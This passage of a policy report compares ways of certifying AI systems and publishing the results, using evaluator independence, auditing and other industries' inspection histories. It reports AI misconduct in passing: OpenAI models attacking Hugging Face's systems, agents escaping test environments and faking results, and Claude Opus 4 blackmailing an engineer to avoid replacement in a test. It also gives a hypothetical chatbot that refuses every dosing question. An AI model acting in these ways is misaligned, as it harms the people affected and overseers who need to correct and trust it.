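Declining payment removes only part of the pressure, as an investigation by METR shows. METR is an outside evaluator that does not accept payment for such assessments. In July, during a test, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the models behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, who is from the research organisation Redwood Research,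 was on contract to METR.

The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model they used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators warned this could weaken their work. A related model might share the blind spots of the models under investigation.

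OpenAI's control over access probably mattered more than the credits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and excluded earlier incidents, its own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could also redact any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

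OpenAI was also quite generous with access. It first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The investigators stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The published findings are not flattering to OpenAI, which counts against the idea that its help secured a favourable report.

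The investigators write in a footnote that they knew their work might make developers less willing to invite outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their worry was reasonable, since a harsh report could prevent the next investigation, but it means that an assessor who takes no fee may still feel pressure to stay on good terms with the company.

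Other arrangements give developers similar control. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while it reviewed the draft. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced a new approach to independent evaluators.

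METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's security incidents already goes further. Anthropic has allowed its staff to share confidential information and has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension.

Public funding does not guarantee access either. Brinsa cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of a frontier release. AISI had no power to require access, and by late October Anthropic had not explained the decision, which may not have been entirely its own.

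Developers sometimes have good reason to set conditions for outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that, after the incidents in outside test environments, the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Some such rules are necessary because a careless tester can endanger people uninvolved in the test. It would be better for a public authority or a standards body to write them, since a developer could use its own rules to keep out critics.

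### Remedies for dependence

SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, so a developer cannot pay an auditor a bonus for a favourable report. The ban does not stop an auditor from losing a client over a fail, because the developer still chooses whom to hire. An auditor that charges $1 million a year would receive the same fee for a pass or a fail, but it would lose $1 million in each following year if the developer replaced it.

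Pooled funding, in which several developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, weakens the financial link between each developer and its auditor. But if developers can still pick their own auditors, lenient auditors will still attract business. Who chooses the auditor therefore matters at least as much as where the money comes from.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from participating developers and assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor could then fail a developer without losing its next assignment. An experiment in Gujarat, India, that assigned environmental auditors at random, paid them centrally and made other changes suggests that such reforms can make audit reports more accurate.

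A weakness of the proposal is that developers could choose whether to join, so those with the most to hide could stay out unless large customers or the law required an audit through the clearinghouse. The federation also warns that US federal agencies are losing some of their independence after recent Supreme Court decisions. A clearinghouse under political pressure could steer difficult audits towards lenient firms, so it should probably assign audits at random and publish the assignments.

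| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | What could still go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit under SB 813 | The company | The company, with a fee that does not depend on the result | The auditor wants the company's business next year. |
| Common fund without assignment | The company | Several companies jointly | Lenient auditors attract more clients. |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Participating companies | A company can stay out. |
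| Government institute such as AISI | The government | Taxpayers | The company can refuse access. |
| METR's OpenAI investigation | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR, with credits from OpenAI | OpenAI controls the scope and access. |

None of these arrangements guarantees access on its own. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. But without a legal right of access, investigators would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

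Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that could be used with any of these arrangements. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms of engagement and wait a set period before moving between an auditing firm and a developer. At their two highest levels of assurance, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. Those levels are not yet practical, so for now readers should at least be able to see who paid, who chose the assessor and who could change the report.

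The question is becoming more pressing because OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science they rely on. Even an independent evaluator would produce unreliable results if its tests were poor.

### Criteria chosen because they are easy to check

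A company can sometimes prove a narrow claim without revealing its secrets. For example, cryptographic methods could let Dosewell's owner show that the model answering customers is the one the auditors tested, without giving anyone a copy. Researchers have developed cryptographic and statistical methods of this kind for claims about AI.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that these methods depend on assumptions nobody has examined properly. To make a claim checkable, researchers must translate a messy question about governance into something a computer can calculate. Paris and colleagues conclude that this translation introduces systematic errors that dishonest developers can exploit and that lead people to trust the process too much.

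This could happen with Dosewell. Customers want to know whether its dosing advice is safe. The pharmacy chain shows that it is running version 3.1 of the model, with a proof that can't be faked. But the proof does not cover the leaflets Dosewell consults, and one of them lists an outdated maximum dose. The chain could even choose to prove the model's identity because it knows the leaflets are unreliable. A customer who reads "cryptographically verified" will probably not think of the leaflets.

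Even a narrow proof is better than a promise. A proof of the model's identity, for example, would catch a company that showed the auditors a safe model and then sold a cheaper one. Brundage and colleagues rely on tools of this kind for their most demanding audits, alongside interviews, inspections and a review of how the company makes decisions, so people still investigate what the proof doesn't cover. The danger is that a certification body might drop a requirement because nobody has found a neat way to measure it.

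Auditors face the same temptation in more ordinary schemes, as with the AI Verify check that a policy document alone can satisfy. If the fee is fixed, an auditor makes more money by reading a policy than by finding out whether staff follow it. A published list of requirements will look equally complete either way, so readers would learn more from a list of what the auditor did to check each one.

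In the worst case, an auditor could sign a report without doing any real checks, by copying the test descriptions from another client's report and changing the name. The public could not tell, and a customer with access to the full document might not notice either. To detect this, someone would have to repeat part of the work. In a moderate-level audit as Brundage and colleagues describe it, the auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests. A second auditor could likewise rerun a sample of the first auditor's tests.

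They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. This body could inspect an auditor's files and revoke its accreditation. It would add to the cost, but it would not need to recheck every audit, because the chance of an inspection would be enough to make fabricating a test risky.

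### Whether companies act on the findings

Even when a published result is accurate, recent and independent, whether it makes the system safer depends on what the company does next. Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of how companies responded to evaluations in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports came from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and contained 1,120 distinct findings.

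The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of the 211, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

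Over almost three and a half years, 25 significant findings received a documented response. Governments also took little visible action. The researchers found some sign of policy use for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case of binding action.

Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the warnings, because a developer may fix a problem quietly, or fix it in the next model without crediting the people who found it. Some developers may also avoid describing a repair because the description would help attackers. But even if developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, the other 77 significant findings would have had no adequate response, and the public could not tell which ones.

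A certification body can refuse its certificate until the company fixes a major fault, whereas most of the evaluators in the Belfer study could only publish their findings. This advantage disappears if the company does not need the certificate or can get one from a more lenient certification body. It also applies only to faults that the certification body treats as major.

The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and they recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the repairs. A certification body could do a simple version of this by listing in its public register the date of each significant fault, the company's response and the result of a retest. For Dosewell, the entry might show that testers found the failures in Spanish in June, that the chain changed the filter in July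 and that a retest in August found harmful answers had fallen from 11% to 2%. If the chain did nothing, the entry would show no response.

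## What happened when other industries published inspection results?

AI certification is too new for anyone to have measured whether publishing its results makes AI systems safer. Inspectors and certifiers have assessed restaurants, hospitals, websites, factories and medical device makers for much longer, and researchers have measured what happened when the grades became public or the rules for auditors changed. The effects were mixed, and seem to have depended on who chose and paid the inspectors, what the inspectors measured, and how easily a business could improve its grade without improving anything else.

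### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to have health inspectors give every restaurant a card for its window. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Cards for lower scores showed the number. Inspectors had long visited each restaurant about twice a year, at random times, and from January 1998 customers could see the results.

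Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied every restaurant inspection in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998 and the tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to display their grade card, and by 3.25 points in cities where display was still voluntary. The theory of unravelling predicts roughly this result, because customers become suspicious of a restaurant that hides its card. But Jin and Leslie caution that the restaurants in voluntary cities may have been preparing for a rule they expected soon.

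Customers paid attention to restaurants' hygiene grade cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. When the cards were compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants graded A and 0.7% at those graded B, and fell by 1% at those graded C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

The higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. Every restaurant received a card at its next inspection, so Jin and Leslie had no ungraded group in the county to compare over the whole period. Inspectors also seem to have become more lenient. After the county introduced the cards, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors were ignoring a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. An AI assessor could be similarly tempted to overlook a harmful answer if a chatbot gave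 101 of them and the limit was 100.

### The dispute over the health effect

Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions to check whether kitchens had really improved. They estimated that the cards had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. They found the estimate cited in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

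Ho and colleagues had also believed the Los Angeles result. While planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for food-borne illness vary too much from year to year to reliably show even a 20% effect. To learn why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added decades of illness reports from doctors and laboratories.

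The longer record showed a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California in the mid-1990s, which investigators linked mainly to eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers responded with stricter safety measures, and cases fell across the region just as Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found an apparent effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

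They also found a statistical problem. Jin and Leslie had compared food-borne illnesses with other digestive illnesses, which restaurant hygiene should not affect, and Los Angeles with the rest of California. The effect of the cards should be the extra change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles minus the extra change in other digestive admissions there. But in their model, Jin and Leslie assumed that both kinds of admission followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising.

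The table shows the difference this makes when the comparison group is the rest of Southern California. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions, so −0.19 is a fall of about 17%.

| Change after the cards, 1995–1999 data | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Food-borne illness, Los Angeles | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Food-borne illness, rest of Southern California | −0.05 | −0.19 |
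| Other digestive illness, Los Angeles | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Other digestive illness, rest of Southern California | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Estimated effect of the cards | −0.28 | +0.02 |

The last row differs slightly from what the other rows imply because of rounding. The original model used a single average, −0.05, for two opposing trends, and so produced a large effect where there was none.

The correction matters less if the comparison is with all of California. The estimated effect of compulsory cards then shrinks from −0.31 to −0.20. It becomes too small to distinguish from zero only after Ho and colleagues also count campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning that the original study left out.

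Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not clearly larger than in the rest of Southern California, but noted that it was much larger than in central and northern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. A spillover also seems less likely in San Diego, which is 120 miles from Los Angeles. The outbreak is the better explanation, because it accounts for the fall in places both with and without the cards.

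The cards may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, and Ho and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that their improved methods could have missed even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand.

*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), a study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Where people see a result matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that putting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A special alert for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a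 further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to get a second.

The Los Angeles restaurant grade cards were simple and hung where people decided whether to eat. Public inspectors, whom the restaurants had not chosen, issued the cards and usually returned about six months later. Few AI certificates meet even two of these conditions. A grade would be easy to add beside a chat window, but six months between inspections is a long time for a chatbot that its owner can change overnight.

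### Surgeons' report cards

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published similar report cards that year. Patients could use the figures to look for a good surgeon, but surgeons could also improve their figures by turning away patients who were likely to die.

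In an invented example, 100 patients need the operation. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 2% risk of dying if they have it. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10% risk if they have the operation and a 20% risk if they don't. A surgeon who operates on everyone will lose 3.6 patients on average, a death rate of 3.6%. A surgeon who operates on only the healthier 80 will have a death rate of 2%, but an average of 5.6 of the original 100 patients will die. Adjusting for illness cannot fully solve this problem because statisticians don't know everything the surgeon knows about each patient.

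*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this with 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. It compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, separately for everyone who had bypass surgery and everyone admitted with a heart attack. Hospitals have little chance to choose heart attack patients because they arrive as emergencies.

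After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states were healthier. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, a rough measure of illness, fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states, with no similar fall among heart attack patients in general. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

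Among patients who had bypass surgery, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier researchers had found a similar fall and judged the report cards a success. But the records of all heart attack patients showed that those who had been in hospital during the previous year, and so were probably sicker, became about two percentage points more likely to return with heart failure, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate clearly rose in only one version of the analysis. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them, and hospital spending rose by about 4%.

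The report cards did some good, because more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that patients were worse off overall, at least at first. Their data cover no more than four years after publication began, and they accept that the long-run benefits could be large. When they compared the two states only with their neighbours, the rise in spending was less certain, but the harm to sicker patients remained.

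The report cards failed because providers could choose which patients counted towards their results. In a well-run AI test, the certification body chooses the questions, so a developer cannot avoid the hard ones in the same way. But the developer can still choose which product to submit and which requests it will answer. If the owner of Dosewell, the invented pharmacy chatbot, made it refuse every question about doses, its rate of harmful answers would drop to zero, but a parent asking at night how much ibuprofen to give a feverish child would get no help. A certification body could discourage this by also publishing how often a chatbot refuses reasonable questions.

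### Web privacy seals

Websites in the 2000s often displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Microsoft, eBay and Direct Revenue all had one. Direct Revenue's advertising software was known for installing itself without permission and disguising itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether such sites were exceptions. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. Its software gave a different email address to each website it visited and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and looked for spyware. Edelman then compared the results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American organisation that handles complaints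 about businesses.

| Among about half a million popular websites | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBB privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBB privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. Certified sites might have done worse just because they were more complicated, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. TRUSTe's members still did worse. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same main result.

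TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, is the clearest real example of adverse selection in certification. It relied heavily on the websites' own descriptions of those practices, charged them up to $7,999 a year, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. In 2004, it cleared Gratis Internet, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users.

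The problem seems to have grown over time. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the older members by their later behaviour. Careless later members may have benefited from a reputation that careful early members built. The same could happen with a new AI certificate if well-known developers are the first to display it.

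TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified. TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were also measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid bundled advertising software, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But customers saw a seal with "trust" in its name, and few would have known what TRUSTe's rules didn't cover.

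BBB was stricter than TRUSTe. It required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it did more checks of its own. Its better result is much less certain than TRUSTe's poor one, because it depends on three untrustworthy sites, and BBB had no advantage among the more complicated sites. Its process was also slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants. A strict certification programme has to attract enough companies to survive, which may be hard if a seal that is easier to get looks just as good to customers.

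Applicants pay for most AI certificates, as they did for TRUSTe's, though some AI certificates are based on much better tests. Nobody has yet repeated Edelman's comparison for AI, but it would not be difficult to send the same dangerous requests to many certified and uncertified chatbots.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution had to hire an auditor every year and send the auditor's report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system was largely corrupt. Auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real emissions were higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for soot and dust from chimneys, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

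The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Another team later remeasured a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were more accurate.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, which suggests that they had been relying on false reports to avoid trouble. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or back-checks would have achieved without the other.

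The audit reports went to the regulator, so the Gujarat study did not test public disclosure. It is still strong evidence that disclosure depends on accurate audits, because publishing the old reports would have misled the people of Gujarat into believing that most of their factories were clean. The plants also faced a regulator that could penalise them or shut them down, whereas an AI company that fails a voluntary audit can often keep selling its product.

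AI certification mostly resembles the old system, since companies choose and pay their auditors. Back-checks should be easier for AI than for factories, because a second assessor can rerun 200 of a chatbot's test questions in minutes without a site visit. But the company would have to keep the tested version available, or the second assessor could not tell a false report from a change in the product. Long tests of AI agents would also need several repeats, because agents may behave differently each time.

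### The PIP breast implants

About 300,000 women around the world received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The implants had CE marking, and TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system.

TÜV Rheinland's assessors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. They never tested the implants or read the business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court later sent PIP's founder to prison. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that the old rules did not generally oblige a certifier to make surprise visits or test devices, although it had to act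 on evidence of a problem. French courts disagreed with one another about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

Patients could see the CE marking but not the assessors' reports. Those reports would probably have looked reassuring if published, because PIP had deceived the assessors. A public description of the assessors' methods might have helped more, because a surgeon or journalist could have noticed that nobody had tested an implant and that PIP always knew when the assessors were coming.

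Publication also had little effect the one time it happened. In 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory and issued a public warning letter about serious faults in how it made implants filled with salt water. European clinics kept using PIP's silicone implants for ten more years.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 changed the inspections and what the public can see. Certifiers must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. For most implants, the manufacturer must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, including a version patients can understand. Certifiers must record in a European database the certificates they issue, suspend, withdraw or refuse, and the regulation makes this information public. A manufacturer must also tell a new certifier about any earlier refusal, which makes it harder to keep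 applying to certifiers until one approves the device. The full audit reports remain confidential.

These rules show that publishing refusals is practical, at least in principle. But the database took so long to build that using it for certificates became compulsory only in May 2026, 16 years after the scandal. The EU's AI database will not list refusals at all. Unannounced checks are easier for AI certifiers, who can use a public chatbot as an ordinary customer would.

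### How far the comparison goes

Leslie was cautious about applying the restaurant results elsewhere, even before anyone had disputed them. Nearly every diner wants a clean kitchen, but people want different things from a health insurer, so one grade would not mean the same thing to all of them. Leslie told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that insurers might also change their behaviour to get a better grade, even where the criteria did not suit them. Grading a general-purpose chatbot raises the same difficulty, because a school and a security firm could reasonably disagree about whether it should explain how a computer virus works.

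*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a blog post by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, draws on sectors such as aviation, cybersecurity and sustainable trade. It warns that badly chosen measures reward the wrong behaviour, as they did for heart surgeons. It also notes that in cybersecurity, a more detailed certificate usually stays accurate for less time. A restaurant's A grade, which summarises many small checks, may therefore stay roughly right for much longer than a chatbot's exact failure rate in Spanish. The post recommends continual monitoring and adding new measures as problems appear.

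AI also lacks good records of harm. Researchers could question the restaurant grades and the surgeons' report cards because hospitals recorded what happened to patients independently of the grades. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that aviation requires incident reports and drug regulators collect reports of side effects, but the United States has no standard, mandatory system for reporting AI failures. If certified chatbots began to score better, nobody could easily tell whether customers were suffering less harm or developers had just learned to pass the test.

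A certification body could make the effects of publishing its results easier to measure by staggering their release. If it certified 200 chatbots, it could publish the detailed results of 100, chosen at random, six months before the rest. It could then test all 200 again with new questions, including some on subjects the published results didn't cover. If the first group improved only on the published subjects, its developers would probably be working towards the test. The delay would leave some customers without useful information, so the certification body should disclose any serious danger immediately.

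## How does publishing certification results compare with other ways of making AI developers transparent?

The public can also learn about AI developers without certification. Developers publish reports about themselves, and laws in New York City and the European Union require some technology users and platforms to publish independent audits. Non-profits and academics grade AI companies without asking them first. The US government has also begun to test models, but it keeps the results secret.

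### The alternatives side by side

The table compares voluntary certification with eight alternatives. SB 53 is California's transparency law for leading AI developers. Developers of general-purpose models can sign and follow the EU code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Local Law 144 is New York City's law on hiring software, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. The two indexes are the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from a team of academics.

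| Arrangement | Who speaks? | Who checks? | Can the public compare companies? | Must bad news appear? | How often do updates come? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certification | The company and the certification body | An auditor, usually chosen and paid by the company | Only by who has which certificate | No | Usually yearly | Suspension or withdrawal |
| System cards | The developer | Outside testers, if the developer invites them | Partly; developers choose their own tests | No | With each major model | Bad publicity |
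| SB 53 | The developer | No one in advance | Partly | Yes for catastrophic risks, in summary | With each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | The developer, mostly to regulators | The EU's AI Office | Hardly | To regulators; seldom to the public | With each new model and after incidents | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
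| Local Law 144 | The employer | An independent auditor | Yes, on one measure | Yes, if the law covers the tool | Yearly | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
| DSA audits | The platform and its auditor | An auditor paid by the platform, then regulators | Partly | Yes, apart from redactions | Yearly | Up to 6% of turnover |
| AI Safety Index | A non-profit | A panel of experts | Yes | Yes, if it is already public | Twice a year | Nothing |
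| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Academics | The same academics | Yes | Missing information lowers the score | About yearly | Nothing |
| US government tests | Hardly anyone | The National Security Agency and other agencies | No | No | Before a release, if the developer takes part | Nothing |

### System cards

Developers usually publish a system card alongside the model it describes. The format grew out of the "model cards" that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019, which were a page or two long. Leading developers' system cards can now exceed a hundred pages.

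System cards sometimes contain bad news that no certificate would. In May 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reported that in 84% of runs of one invented scenario, the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic already had its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a reader could not have learned about the blackmail from it.

The developer of a model chooses the tests for its model card, runs most of them and writes the summary. Two developers may test for the same danger with different questions, and one may try much harder to draw out the worst answers. If their cards report failure rates of 2% and 5%, the model with the 5% rate could still be the safer one. Developers can also publish voluntary cards late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card.

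### SB 53: compulsory self-disclosure

California has since made part of this practice compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that only the most advanced models reach. If a developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information satisfies this requirement, so the leading developers could keep their existing format.

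These larger developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to catastrophic risks. They must follow it, review it at least once a year, and justify any material change within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details on the same terms as auditors under SB 813.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing laws like California's SB 53, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. In California, verification is the weaker part of this approach. SB 53 does not require an audit, and a developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluator took part. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but to enforce this, the Attorney General would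 first have to find out that a statement was false.

The fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law classes as large. Only the Attorney General can seek a fine.

A framework can also be too vague to break. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a company could follow its framework without taking those steps.

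SB 53 may even encourage vague frameworks, because a developer is easier to fine if its promises are precise. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. They also calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would score 51%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the vagueness. The scores measure written commitments, though, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

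#### Incidents the public does not see

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, which may show how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

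The definition of an incident is narrow. Two of its four categories require a death or an injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

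OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems in July without triggering California's first AI safety law. The law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which is relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing these risks if they reasonably believe there is a specific and substantial danger and report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it does little to help evaluators or certification bodies that rely on candid interviews.

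### The EU code of practice

The EU code gives regulators much more information than SB 53, but it may give the public less. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. For the most advanced models, signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. On request, they must also supply detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, test results and safeguards.

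The developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary for a model that is as safe as, or safer than, an earlier one that meets the code's conditions. Someone who wants to compare two such models may therefore find no summary of either published under the EU's code.

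Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

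The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reporting rules cover many more events than SB 53. For example, a cyberattack that injured nobody could qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach. But customers would not learn from even a thorough report that they were using the model involved.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

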